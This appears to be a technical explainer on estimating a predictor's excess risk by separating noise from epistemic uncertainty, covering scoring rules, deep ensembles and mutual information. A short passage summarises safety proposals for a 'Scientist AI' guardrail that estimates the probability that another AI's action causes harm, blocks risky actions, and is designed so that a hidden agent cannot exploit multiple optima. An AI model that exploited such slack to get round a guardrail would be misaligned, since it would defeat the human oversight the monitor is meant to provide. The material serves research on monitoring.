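# Separating noise from ignorance to estimate a predictor's excess risk

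## What excess risk is and why noise hides it

Excess risk is the part of a predictor's expected error that the best possible predictor with the same information would avoid. The rest comes from randomness in the outcome, which machine-learning researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. A forecast of 50 per cent earns the same poor score for heads on a fair coin as for tomorrow's sunrise, but only the sunrise forecast can be improved.

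Researchers use a second term, epistemic uncertainty, for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but they disagree on how to measure it. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, write that the field has no common formal definition of either kind of uncertainty and relies on many ad hoc ones. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, proposed excess risk itself as the measure because it counts every avoidable error, including error from using the wrong kind of model. Excess risk is hard to estimate in practice because data show only the total loss, not how much of it comes from noise and how much from poor prediction.

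### Risk, noise and excess

A predictor f takes an input x, say a morning's weather readings, and returns a prediction f(x), which may be a number or a probability for each possible outcome. A loss function l(y, f(x)) scores that prediction once the outcome y arrives, with lower scores better. Since different outcomes can follow the same x, what matters is the average over them, the pointwise risk:

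R(f, x) = E[ l(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Averaging this over inputs as well gives the overall risk, R(f).

The Bayes predictor, f⋆, makes the prediction with the lowest pointwise risk at every x. Despite its name it involves no prior and no updating: it is what someone would predict who already knew the true distribution of outcomes at x. Several predictors may tie for the title, but they all have the same pointwise risk, and that shared value is the noise, A(x) = R(f⋆, x). The excess risk is what remains:

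ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

It is never negative, and it is zero at x only if f does as well there as any predictor could.

These definitions assume that x has a true outcome distribution. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a photograph of a pigeon. The "true probability of cat" has no clear meaning for that picture, so neither does the excess risk.

### Squared loss and log loss

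Suppose the outcome is a number with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the loss is the squared error. Write the error Y − f(x) as (Y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − f(x)) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because Y − μ(x) does, which leaves

R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero when f(x) = μ(x). So the Bayes predictor is the true mean, the noise is the variance of the outcome, and the excess risk is the squared distance from the prediction to the true mean. Lahlou and colleagues state the result for Gaussian outcomes, but the same algebra works for any outcome with a mean and a variance.

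For classification the usual choice is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Let p be the true distribution over classes at x and q the prediction. Then

R(f, x) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So under log loss, the Bayes predictor outputs the true probabilities, the noise is their entropy, and the excess is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

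Take a class of mornings on which the true chance of rain is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.6. With natural logarithms, which give the answer in units called nats:

- risk: −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.551
- noise: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325
- excess: 0.551 − 0.325 = 0.226

Well over half of this forecaster's expected loss would remain if the forecasts were perfect.

Both cases belong to one family. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Kotelevskii and Panov show that under any such rule the excess is a Bregman divergence, a type of distance built from a convex function. With two outcomes, the noise plotted against the true probability p forms an arch. For a fixed forecast q, the risk is a straight line in p that touches the arch at p = q, and the excess is the vertical gap between the line and the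 arch.

The answer depends a good deal on the choice of loss. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros. Zero-one loss records only whether the top-ranked class was right. It is not strictly proper, because many forecasts share a top class and so receive the same loss.

| Loss | Noise | Excess | Rain example: noise + excess = risk |
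|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | entropy of p | KL divergence from p to q | 0.325 + 0.226 = 0.551 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ pₖ² | Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² | 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − largest pₖ | largest pₖ − true probability of the forecast's top class | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |

If the true chance of rain is well above 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 is a poor probability estimate, but it still correctly favors guessing rain. Any claim that a predictor is "close to optimal" therefore needs to specify the loss.

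### What held-out loss shows

We usually test a predictor by averaging its loss on held-out data, which are examples it did not train on. That average estimates R(f), which is the average noise plus the average excess. A regression model with a mean squared error of 4 may be a perfect model of an outcome with variance 4, or it may miss a perfectly predictable outcome by 2 every time.

In the rain example, suppose the forecast is 0.6 on a thousand mornings and it rains on 900 of them. One possibility is that each morning had a 0.9 chance of rain. Another is that the readings determined the outcome every morning, with rain certain on 900 and impossible on 100, and the forecaster failed to tell them apart. The average held-out loss is 0.551 in both cases. In the first, 0.325 is noise and 0.226 is excess; in the second, all 0.551 is excess. Comparing the forecasts with the frequency of rain helps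 a little, because it shows that 0.9 would have been a better constant forecast than 0.6, and that correction removes 0.226 in either case. The remaining 0.325 could still be noise or excess, and with a single label per input, no amount of data can settle which without further assumptions, as a later section explains.

Held-out loss is still useful for comparing predictors and bounding their excess risk. The noise is the same for two predictors tested on the same inputs, so the difference between their risks equals the difference between their excess risks. If another predictor's average loss is 0.1 nats lower than f's, f's excess is at least 0.1 nats. And since the noise cannot be negative under any of the losses above, the total risk is an upper limit on the excess. When Lahlou and colleagues have no estimate of the noise, they use a second model's prediction of the total loss as a pessimistic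 estimate of the excess. Comparing predictors ranks them but doesn't show how far each one is from the lowest achievable risk.

### A limited model class and limited data

Why would a trained predictor have any excess at all? One cause is that the learner could never have reached the Bayes predictor. Call the set of predictors it can reach H, and the member of H with the lowest overall risk h⋆. If f⋆ is not in H, the model is misspecified. The other cause is that the learner had only finite data and finite computation, and so ended up at some f other than h⋆. The average excess splits accordingly:

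R(f) − R(f⋆) = [R(h⋆) − R(f⋆)] + [R(f) − R(h⋆)]

Lahlou and colleagues call the first bracket model uncertainty and the second approximation uncertainty. Learning theory textbooks usually call the first bracket "approximation error", so calling the first "misspecification" and the second "finite-data error" avoids confusion.

For example, let x be uniform between −1 and 1, let the true mean of the outcome be x², and let the learner fit straight lines under squared loss. The best line is flat, at height 1/3. Its excess at x is (x² − 1/3)², which is 4/9 at either end of the range and averages 4/45, or about 0.089. More data cannot reduce this average while the learner can fit only straight lines. A line a + bx fitted to a finite sample adds an average of (a − 1/3)² + b²/3, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

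The finite-data term is guaranteed to be nonnegative only on average over inputs. It can be negative at a single input, because h⋆ is the best compromise over all inputs and may not be the best choice at that one. For example, a flat line fitted too low, at 0.2, has an excess of 0.04 at x = 0, where the best line has 0.111.

Lahlou and colleagues think the misspecification term does not vanish for neural networks, despite their flexibility, because it depends on the set of predictors that training reaches in practice. Regularisation (penalties on complexity), early stopping, the quirks of the optimiser and the compute budget all narrow that set. They add that the set can also depend on the training data, so new examples from a region where the network is systematically wrong may widen it and reduce the bias there. The line between the two brackets is therefore much less clear for neural networks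 than for straight lines, which is one reason to estimate their sum.

### Noise depends on the inputs

Noise depends on both the world and the inputs available to the predictor. Kotelevskii and Panov similarly describe aleatoric uncertainty as an inherent property of the data "given a particular choice of design".

Suppose a barometer is available on the mornings from the earlier example, when the chance of rain was 0.9. On half of them it reads low and rain is certain; on the other half it reads high and the chance is 0.8. With the barometer among the permitted inputs, the average noise falls from 0.325 to 0.250 nats. A forecaster who still forecasts 0.6 every morning has the same risk as before, 0.551 nats, so the excess rises from 0.226 to 0.301. The weather and the forecasts are unchanged, but the forecaster is now compared with the best forecast that uses the barometer.

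Adding an input either lowers the average noise or leaves it unchanged, because a predictor can ignore the new variable. Under log loss, the noise falls by the average KL divergence from the true distribution given all the inputs to the true distribution given only the old ones. If a predictor ignores the new input, its excess risk rises by the same amount.

Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) give an extreme example in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of summer-school slides. They list numbers beginning 116, 304, 194, 341 and ending 156, and ask for the next one. Each number is 237 times the previous one, modulo 971, so the next is 74, though the list looks random. The rule produces every number from 1 to 970 once before it repeats. A predictor that sees neither the previous number nor the position in the sequence can therefore do no better than give each number a probability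 of 1/970, and the noise is ln 970, or 6.88 nats. Once the previous number is an input, the noise is zero, and the same uniform forecast has an excess risk of 6.88 nats. Someone who has the previous number but has not spotted the rule could easily mistake all 6.88 nats for noise. Chau and colleagues conclude that a learner unsure of the process behind the data must also be unsure how much noise there is, so it cannot quantify the noise precisely until its epistemic uncertainty is gone.

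### Who needs the number

In active learning, a system chooses which examples people should label next. Ranking inputs by total risk would waste labels on those where the outcome is noisy and the prediction is already as good as it can be. Excess risk identifies the inputs where the prediction can still improve.

A similar choice arises for systems that can decline to answer. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor that abstains when its expected regret (its expected gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor) exceeds a set threshold. Such a system would answer "50 per cent" to a question about a fair coin but abstain where its probabilities are likely to be poor. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scores abstaining systems on the share of inputs they accept, their risk over those inputs and, separately, their regret. Its framework assumes that a parametric model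 with unknown parameters generated the data, which rules out misspecification.

Some safety proposals also rely on a predictor being close to optimal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The training objective is meant to have a single optimum at the correct conditional probability, because a hidden agent could otherwise choose among several equally valid answers. With finite computing power, the network does not reach that optimum. The paper suggests estimating the remaining error with methods for epistemic uncertainty, then making the threshold stricter to allow for it.

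*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later formal version, defines the target more exactly as the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset. The training objective is zero only when the prediction equals the posterior. Decisions that depend on a threshold include a margin as wide as the bound on the distance between prediction and posterior, but quantifying the error left by limited computation is "left to future work". The paper acknowledges that the posterior may itself be wrong if the data are thin or the model is misspecified. A predictor could therefore reach zero on this objective and still have excess risk, which here means the gap to the true distribution.

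For a yes-or-no outcome, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a prediction with an excess of ε nats lies within √(ε/2) of the true probability. A guardrail that uses this bound to guarantee a margin of one percentage point needs an excess of at most 0.0002 nats. On the rainy mornings above, the noise alone is 0.325 nats, more than a thousand times as large.

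## Ensemble disagreement and what it measures

Held-out loss does not separate noise from excess, so an estimate of excess risk needs another source of information, most commonly a set of other predictors. A practitioner trains several networks for the same task and uses the spread of their predictions at an input, their disagreement, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty there. The intuition is that the networks will agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the data do not. Measuring disagreement requires no labels because it compares the predictions only with each other, but for the same reason it cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

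### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. Each network outputs a probability distribution and trains on a strictly proper scoring rule. A classifier outputs class probabilities and trains on log loss. A regression network has two outputs, a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x), and training minimises

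½ ln σₘ²(x) + (y − μₘ(x))² / 2σₘ²(x)

which is log loss for a Gaussian forecast, up to a constant.

The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. An older method, bagging, trains each member on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size. Such a sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, so they trained every member on the full dataset. They recommended five members as a default.

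The ensemble's forecast is the plain average of the members' distributions. In regression this average has mean f̄(x), the average of the μₘ(x), and variance

(1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

People usually treat the average of the ensemble members' variances as the noise and the spread of their means, called the disagreement, as the epistemic uncertainty. For classifiers, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences from each member's probabilities to the ensemble average. With M members, this sum is M times the mutual information covered in the next section.

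Their experiments showed that the averaged forecast improves with more members and becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of letters shown to networks trained on digits. The experiments did not measure excess risk, because nobody knows the true probabilities for such images.

### What averaging gains

Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions at one input, f̄ their mean and μ the true mean of the outcome. Under squared loss, each member's excess risk is (fₘ − μ)². Write fₘ − μ as (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − μ), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from f̄ sum to zero, which leaves

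(1/M) Σ (fₘ − μ)² = (f̄ − μ)² + (1/M) Σ (fₘ − f̄)²

In words, the members' average excess equals the excess of their mean plus the disagreement.

Suppose the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 4, and three members predict 12, 13 and 14. Their excess risks are 4, 9 and 16, which average 9.67. The mean prediction, 13, has an excess risk of 9. The disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, which is the difference between the average excess risk and the excess risk of the mean prediction. The noise adds 4 to every predictor's risk, so it cancels out of this difference. If the true mean were 13 or 100, the disagreement would still be 0.67, but the excess risk of the mean prediction would be 0 in the first case and 7,569 in the second.

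Disagreement measures how much the averaged prediction improves on a typical member. It is a lower limit on the members' average excess risk, but it sets no upper or lower limit on the excess risk of the averaged prediction, which is the one people use. This improvement also appears in held-out loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.959 nats for one network and 0.789 for the average of ten, an improvement of 0.17 nats.

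Log loss has a similar identity, but it depends on how one averages the forecasts. Suppose two forecasts give rain a probability of 0.5 and 0.7 when the true chance is 0.9. Their excesses average 0.242 nats. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a forecast of 0.604 with an excess of 0.221 nats. This reduction of 0.021 nats depends only on the two forecasts. With the ordinary average, 0.6, the reduction also depends on the true chance of rain. It is 0.016 nats here but would be 0.023 if the true chance were 0.5.

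Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove a related result for every strictly proper loss. They reverse the usual roles by drawing outcomes from the model and scoring the true distribution on them. The resulting risk splits into a bias, the disagreement among the models and the models' average entropy. The formula for disagreement depends on the loss. Whichever loss is used, disagreement and entropy can be computed from the models alone, but the bias requires the true distribution.

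### When disagreement tracks distance from the truth

Disagreement can still be a good guide to excess if the members err in the right way. Write each prediction as fₘ = μ + b + eₘ, where b is the error that all members share and the eₘ are independent errors with mean zero and variance v. Then, on average,

- disagreement = v(1 − 1/M)
- excess of the mean = b² + v/M

If b is zero, multiplying disagreement by M/(M − 1) estimates a typical member's excess, and dividing it by M − 1 estimates the excess of the mean. For the members at 12, 13 and 14, these estimates are 1 and 0.33, but the true values are 9.67 and 9 because nearly all of the error is shared.

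Active learning only has to rank inputs by excess risk, so the shared error need not be zero. If b² rises and falls with v across inputs, those with more disagreement would also have more excess risk, although the estimated amounts would be wrong. Ordinary training does not ensure that b² and v vary together.

A Bayesian argument instead assumes that the truth is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the members. This holds, from the learner's point of view, when the members are samples from a correct posterior. The expected excess of the mean is then v(1 + 1/M), which for a large ensemble is nearly the same as the disagreement. If 100 members are instead scattered around the truth, the excess of the mean is only about a hundredth of the disagreement. Converting disagreement into excess therefore requires knowing what kind of variation the members represent.

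### Variation from the data and from training

A trained network would have come out differently with another random seed or with another dataset of the same size. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, call these procedural and data uncertainty, and separate them with the law of total variance:

total variance = average over datasets of (variance across seeds) + variance across datasets of (average over seeds)

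The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their spread reflects only the variation across seeds. If sampling error in that dataset shifts every member's predictions in the same direction, the shift is part of the shared error b.

Jiménez and colleagues measured what ensembles miss on an artificial problem whose true mean oscillates rapidly on the left of the input range, where noise is low, and changes slowly on the right, where noise is high. As a reference, they drew 20 datasets, trained 10 networks on each, and computed the variance of all 200 networks' predictions. With 100 training examples, this variance was 0.041, while the disagreement of a deep ensemble was 0.007. The ensemble's mean was off by 0.147 on average, and the square of that error is 0.022, about three times the disagreement.

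They also predicted the logarithm of trip duration from records of New York taxi trips. Since nobody can draw fresh datasets from the same months of traffic, they split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. Their results imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. A deep ensemble trained on 1 per cent of the trips had an average disagreement of 0.0083, which is 86 per cent of the procedural part and 64 per cent of the total. The ensemble also fell short on most individual trips, though the paper gives the share as 80 per cent in one place and 70 in another.

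| Average variance of predictions | Artificial, 100 examples | Artificial, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

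Monte Carlo dropout makes repeated predictions with a single network while switching off units at random. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both approximate a Bayesian posterior over a network's weights. Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods they evaluated gave less variance than the reference on the artificial problem, but their own averages for these two Bayesian methods are far above it. The evidence supports their claim only for ensembles and dropout, since these Bayesian approximations often gave much too much variance.

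The lack of data variation also cannot easily explain the whole gap on the artificial problem. The procedural part was the larger one at almost every input, so it probably made up at least half of the 0.041, and an ensemble that captured all of it should have scored well above 0.007. Training differences may explain some of this shortfall, since the reference networks made 500 passes over their data, whereas the ensemble's settings included runs of 50 and 250. The lack of data variation explains the taxi results better, because there the ensemble came close to the procedural part.

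In these tests, ensemble members trained on different bootstrap samples disagreed no more than members trained on a shared dataset. Each sample was 60 per cent the size of the training set. Bootstrapping should restore some data variation, since each member sees a different dataset, but Jiménez and colleagues note that resampling finite data only approximates drawing new data from the world.

### How bias enters the noise estimate

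An error that leaves no trace in the disagreement can turn up in the other half of the ensemble's output, the estimate of the noise. Consider a regression network whose mean output is stuck at f(x) while its variance output s is free to adjust. Training minimises the expected value of ½ ln s + (Y − f(x))²/2s, and the best choice is

s = E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

This learned variance is the network's entire pointwise risk, noise plus excess. With a true mean of 10 and a noise variance of 4, members whose predictions are stuck at 12, 13 and 14 would learn variances of 8, 13 and 20. The ensemble's estimates would then be 13.67 for the noise and 0.67 for the epistemic uncertainty. These numbers would suggest that the prediction could hardly improve, but the excess risk of the ensemble's mean prediction is 9, more than twice the noise.

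The formula describes a network that has learned its expected error on new outcomes. A network that has memorised its training labels has very small training errors, so it may learn a variance that is too low. On the artificial problem, though, Jiménez and colleagues found that the learned variance was inflated, as the formula predicts. On the left, where the outcome has almost no noise, the networks failed to follow the oscillations, and their variance outputs included the resulting errors as if they were noise. The ensemble's average error in estimating the noise's standard deviation fell from 0.235 with 100 examples to 0.122 with 500, but the overestimate on the left persisted.

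On the taxi data, the effect was tiny on average. The ensemble estimated a noise variance of 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for similar networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, though the gap was wider where the predictions were more biased. This comparison is a weak test because any bias that remained after training on the larger set would inflate both estimates.

### Disagreement left over from initialisation

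Even the procedural part of the variance depends on choices that have little to do with what the data leave undetermined. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out an exact case in which the model is linear, f(x) = x·w, with more weights than training examples, and the labels contain no noise. Each ensemble member draws its starting weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α, then follows gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, until it fits the data perfectly.

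Every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training therefore cannot move the weights in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs, and in those directions each member keeps its random starting values. Let P be the projection onto these untouched directions. Every member ends with the same weights in the directions that the data cover, so the variance of the members' predictions at a query x is

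α² ‖Px‖²

The factor ‖Px‖² measures how much of the query lies in directions absent from the training data. The other factor, α², is a setting of the optimiser. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small depending on the choice of α.

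Suppose the true weights are (3, 5) and the only training input is (1, 0), with label 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 and leaves the second wherever it started. At (2, 0), every member correctly predicts 6, so the disagreement is zero. At (1, 1), the truth is 8, but a large ensemble's mean prediction is about 3, so its excess risk is about 25. The disagreement there is α², which is 0.01 if α is 0.1 and 100 if α is 10. The nonzero disagreement correctly indicates that the data don't determine the answer at (1, 1), but its size is unrelated to the error.

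Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, repeating the experiment ten times at each of 11 values of α. The median relative error was 1.9 per cent, about what chance alone would produce in an average of ten repeats, so the formula fits as closely as the experiment could show. Across the range of α, the ensemble variance changed by a factor of about 100,000 while the true posterior variance stayed the same.

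The check confirms the algebra for linear models, but practical networks are nonlinear, and their training stops early and uses noisy labels. Young places them between this case and an opposite one, in which training drives all members to the same predictor and disagreement falls to zero even though uncertainty remains. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) also point out in *JUCAL* that initialisation, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout and bootstrapping all affect the size of the disagreement, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without considering disagreement.

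To remedy this, they correct the scale afterwards. For classifiers, they rescale the members' logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) with two constants. One makes every member more or less confident, and the other stretches or shrinks the members' distances from their mean. They choose the pair that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. On text classification tasks, this reduced log loss by up to 15 per cent compared with existing calibration methods. However, the constants are the same for every input, so the correction cannot create disagreement where all the members agree on a wrong answer. A low held-out log loss also does not show that each of the two parts is right, because the loss depends only on the combined forecast.

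### Members that sample a posterior

The mismatch between α and τ suggests its own solution, which is to draw the starting weights from the prior. In Young's noiseless linear case, setting α equal to τ makes the ensemble variance exactly right. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a more general procedure that also handles noisy labels. Each member does the following:

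1. Add fresh Gaussian noise, with the same variance σ² as the real noise, to every training label.
2. Draw a random set of weights θ̃ from the prior, whose variance is λ.
3. Find the weights θ that minimise Σ (noisy label − x·θ)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ − θ̃‖².

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the result is an exact sample from the posterior. The simplest case, estimating one number θ from n noisy measurements, shows why. The minimiser is a weighted average of the noisy labels and the prior draw:

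θ = (Σ ỹᵢ/σ² + θ̃/λ) / (n/σ² + 1/λ)

Its mean is the posterior mean because the added noise averages to zero and θ̃ averages to the prior mean. In the numerator, the noisy labels contribute a variance of n/σ² and the prior draw contributes 1/λ. Dividing their sum by the square of the denominator gives 1/(n/σ² + 1/λ), which is the posterior variance. The label noise provides variation that a single fixed dataset lacks, and the prior draw provides variation in directions the data don't cover.

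For neural networks, Osband and colleagues give each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights, and train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. Where there are data, the trainable network compensates for the fixed one and the members agree. Elsewhere they disagree because their fixed networks differ. An ordinary bootstrap ensemble can lack this variation. If every reward an agent has seen is zero, every resampled dataset contains only zeros, and all the members may predict zero even in places the agent has never visited. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, ensembles with these random priors clearly outperformed ensembles without them. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the members are no longer exact posterior samples once the model is nonlinear.

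Exact samples would satisfy the Bayesian condition only if the prior and the model were right. Disagreement would then match the expected excess risk of the mean. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted to a curve, more data would shrink the disagreement towards zero but would not remove the best line's excess risk.

The procedure also requires the noise variance as an input. With a very wide prior and 100 measurements whose true noise variance is 4, the members should have a variance of 0.04. Assuming a noise variance of 16 would give 0.16 instead, and assuming 1 would give 0.01. A variance output trained in the usual way does not reliably supply the right value, because it can include error from the model's own bias. For their deep networks, Osband and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with bootstrap resampling, which needs no stated variance but only approximates the effect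 of new data.

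## Mutual information as a model's own estimate of its excess risk

For classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of ensemble member. Averaging conflicting forecasts spreads out the probabilities, so the averaged forecast has more entropy than its members have on average. The mutual information is this difference in entropy. It equals the excess risk the averaged forecast would have if the truth were one of the members, picked at random. An ensemble can therefore estimate its own excess risk without labels, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption that the truth resembles a random member.

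### Splitting the entropy

Let q₁, …, q_M be the members' class probabilities at one input, q̄ their plain average and H the entropy. Then

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σ H(qₘ) + I

where I is the mutual information. People usually call the left side the total uncertainty, the average entropy the aleatoric part and I the epistemic part. Three pairs of rain forecasts show how the split works, in nats:

| Members' chance of rain | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
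|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.673 | 0.652 | 0.021 |

The top two pairs both average to a forecast of 0.5, so nobody could tell them apart from the averaged forecast alone.

The formula entered machine learning through active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to choose the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly is hard because there may be very many parameters, and every combination of candidate input and possible label needs its own updated posterior. But mutual information is symmetric, so the label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore use a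 single posterior and the entropies of predicted labels, which are easy to compute. Their criterion favours inputs where individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting forecasts, and it gives a coin known to be fair a score of zero.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used the same split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks with complex noise. They compared mutual information with total entropy for choosing new training examples, over 150 rounds on three artificial problems. Mutual information led to a better test log-likelihood on the problem where the noise varied across inputs (−1.79 against −1.92), and the gain was larger on a simulated control problem with abrupt random dynamics (1.18 against 0.57). On the third problem the results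 were almost equal, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. These results support using mutual information to rank inputs, but the experiments did not test whether its size matches the excess risk.

### From disagreement to excess risk

The link to excess risk takes one short calculation. Write qₘ(k) for the probability that member m gives to class k. The average KL divergence from the members to their mean is

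(1/M) Σₘ KL(qₘ ‖ q̄) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ qₘ(k) ln qₘ(k) − (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ qₘ(k) ln q̄(k)

The first double sum on the right, divided by M, is the negative of the average entropy. In the second, ln q̄(k) is the same for every member, so averaging over members turns qₘ(k) into q̄(k) and leaves −Σₖ q̄(k) ln q̄(k), which is H(q̄). The right side is therefore H(q̄) minus the average entropy, which is the mutual information I.

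Under log loss, KL(qₘ ‖ q̄) is the excess risk of the averaged forecast if member m is exactly right, and I is the average of this excess risk over the members. If the members forecast 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged forecast of 0.5 has an excess risk of 0.368 nats whichever member is right. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats, and the remaining 0.325 nats is noise.

Like disagreement under squared loss, mutual information does not depend on the true probability. If the true chance of rain is 0.9, the divided pair and the unanimous pair both forecast 0.5 and have a true excess of 0.368, but the mutual information is 0.368 for the divided pair and zero for the unanimous pair. If the true chance is 0.5, neither pair has any excess, yet the mutual information of each is unchanged. For the members at 0.5 and 0.7, the averaged forecast has an excess of 0.226 when the true chance is 0.9, nearly eleven times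 the mutual information of 0.021.

The estimate can be useful even if it is wrong at individual inputs. Over a group of inputs with the same set of member forecasts, it is correct on average if the true probabilities are distributed the way those forecasts are. Repeated labels can help check this condition, because the more the true probabilities vary around a given average, the more often two independent labels for the same input agree.

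### Minimum excess risk

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, turned this reading into a theorem. In their setting, the true parameters W are a random draw from a known prior. Given W, the n training examples Zⁿ and a new input X with its outcome Y come independently from the model. They then compare two predictors, one that sees the training data and the new input, and one that knows W itself. The minimum excess risk is the difference between the lowest expected losses that the two can achieve:

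MER = R(Y | X, Zⁿ) − R(Y | X, W)

Under log loss, this difference equals I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ), the mutual information between the parameters and the new outcome given the data and the input. Averaging the model's forecasts over the posterior achieves this excess risk. Any other predictor trained on the same data has at least as much excess risk on average, so the mutual information is also a lower bound for non-Bayesian learners.

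For a coin with an unknown chance of heads and a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the best forecast before any flips is 0.5, and the minimum excess risk is 0.193 nats. The risk falls to 0.039 after 10 flips and 0.0048 after 100. Xu and Raginsky show that, for a sufficiently smooth model with d parameters, the minimum excess risk shrinks at a rate of d/(2n), which is 0.005 for one parameter and 100 flips. They also prove that it never rises as the dataset grows. This result applies to the average over possible truths and datasets, and a later section compares it with Young's two-region example.

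The mutual information also bounds the excess risk under other losses. For zero-one loss, the minimum excess risk is at most √(I/2). After 100 flips of the coin, this bound is 0.049 but the actual value is about 0.0025, so the bound can be very loose. Xu and Raginsky left matching lower bounds as an open problem, which *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) addressed.

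All of this assumes that the prior and the model family are correct. Suppose a learner allows only two coins, with a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of heads, when the real chance is 0.9. After enough flips, the posterior settles on 0.7 and the mutual information falls to nearly zero, but the excess risk stays at 0.116 nats however many flips follow. The members of a neural network ensemble are also usually not posterior samples, and their spread can depend on the scale of the starting weights, as the previous section described.

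### Other losses and other stand-ins for the truth

Excess risk compares a prediction with the truth. Since the truth is unknown, something has to stand in for it, and Kotelevskii and Panov derive a family of measures by varying both sides of the comparison. Either side can be a randomly chosen member or the averaged forecast. Under log loss, members at 0.9 and 0.1 give these values:

| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction to score | Name | Value in nats |
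|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | Averaged forecast | Mutual information | 0.368 |
| Random member | Independently chosen member | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.879 |
| Averaged forecast | Random member | Reverse mutual information | 0.511 |
| Averaged forecast | Averaged forecast | None | 0 |

The pairwise value is the sum of the mutual information and its reverse. It is the relevant measure for someone who trains several networks but deploys only one, because it includes the added risk from not averaging. For someone who deploys the average, the relevant measure is the mutual information alone.

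Alamri and colleagues object that trying every combination produces many measures but gives no reason to prefer any of them. They also show that some of the alternatives can be infinite. If one member gives a class zero probability and another does not, both the pairwise and the reverse measures are infinite. Mutual information is always finite, because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller.

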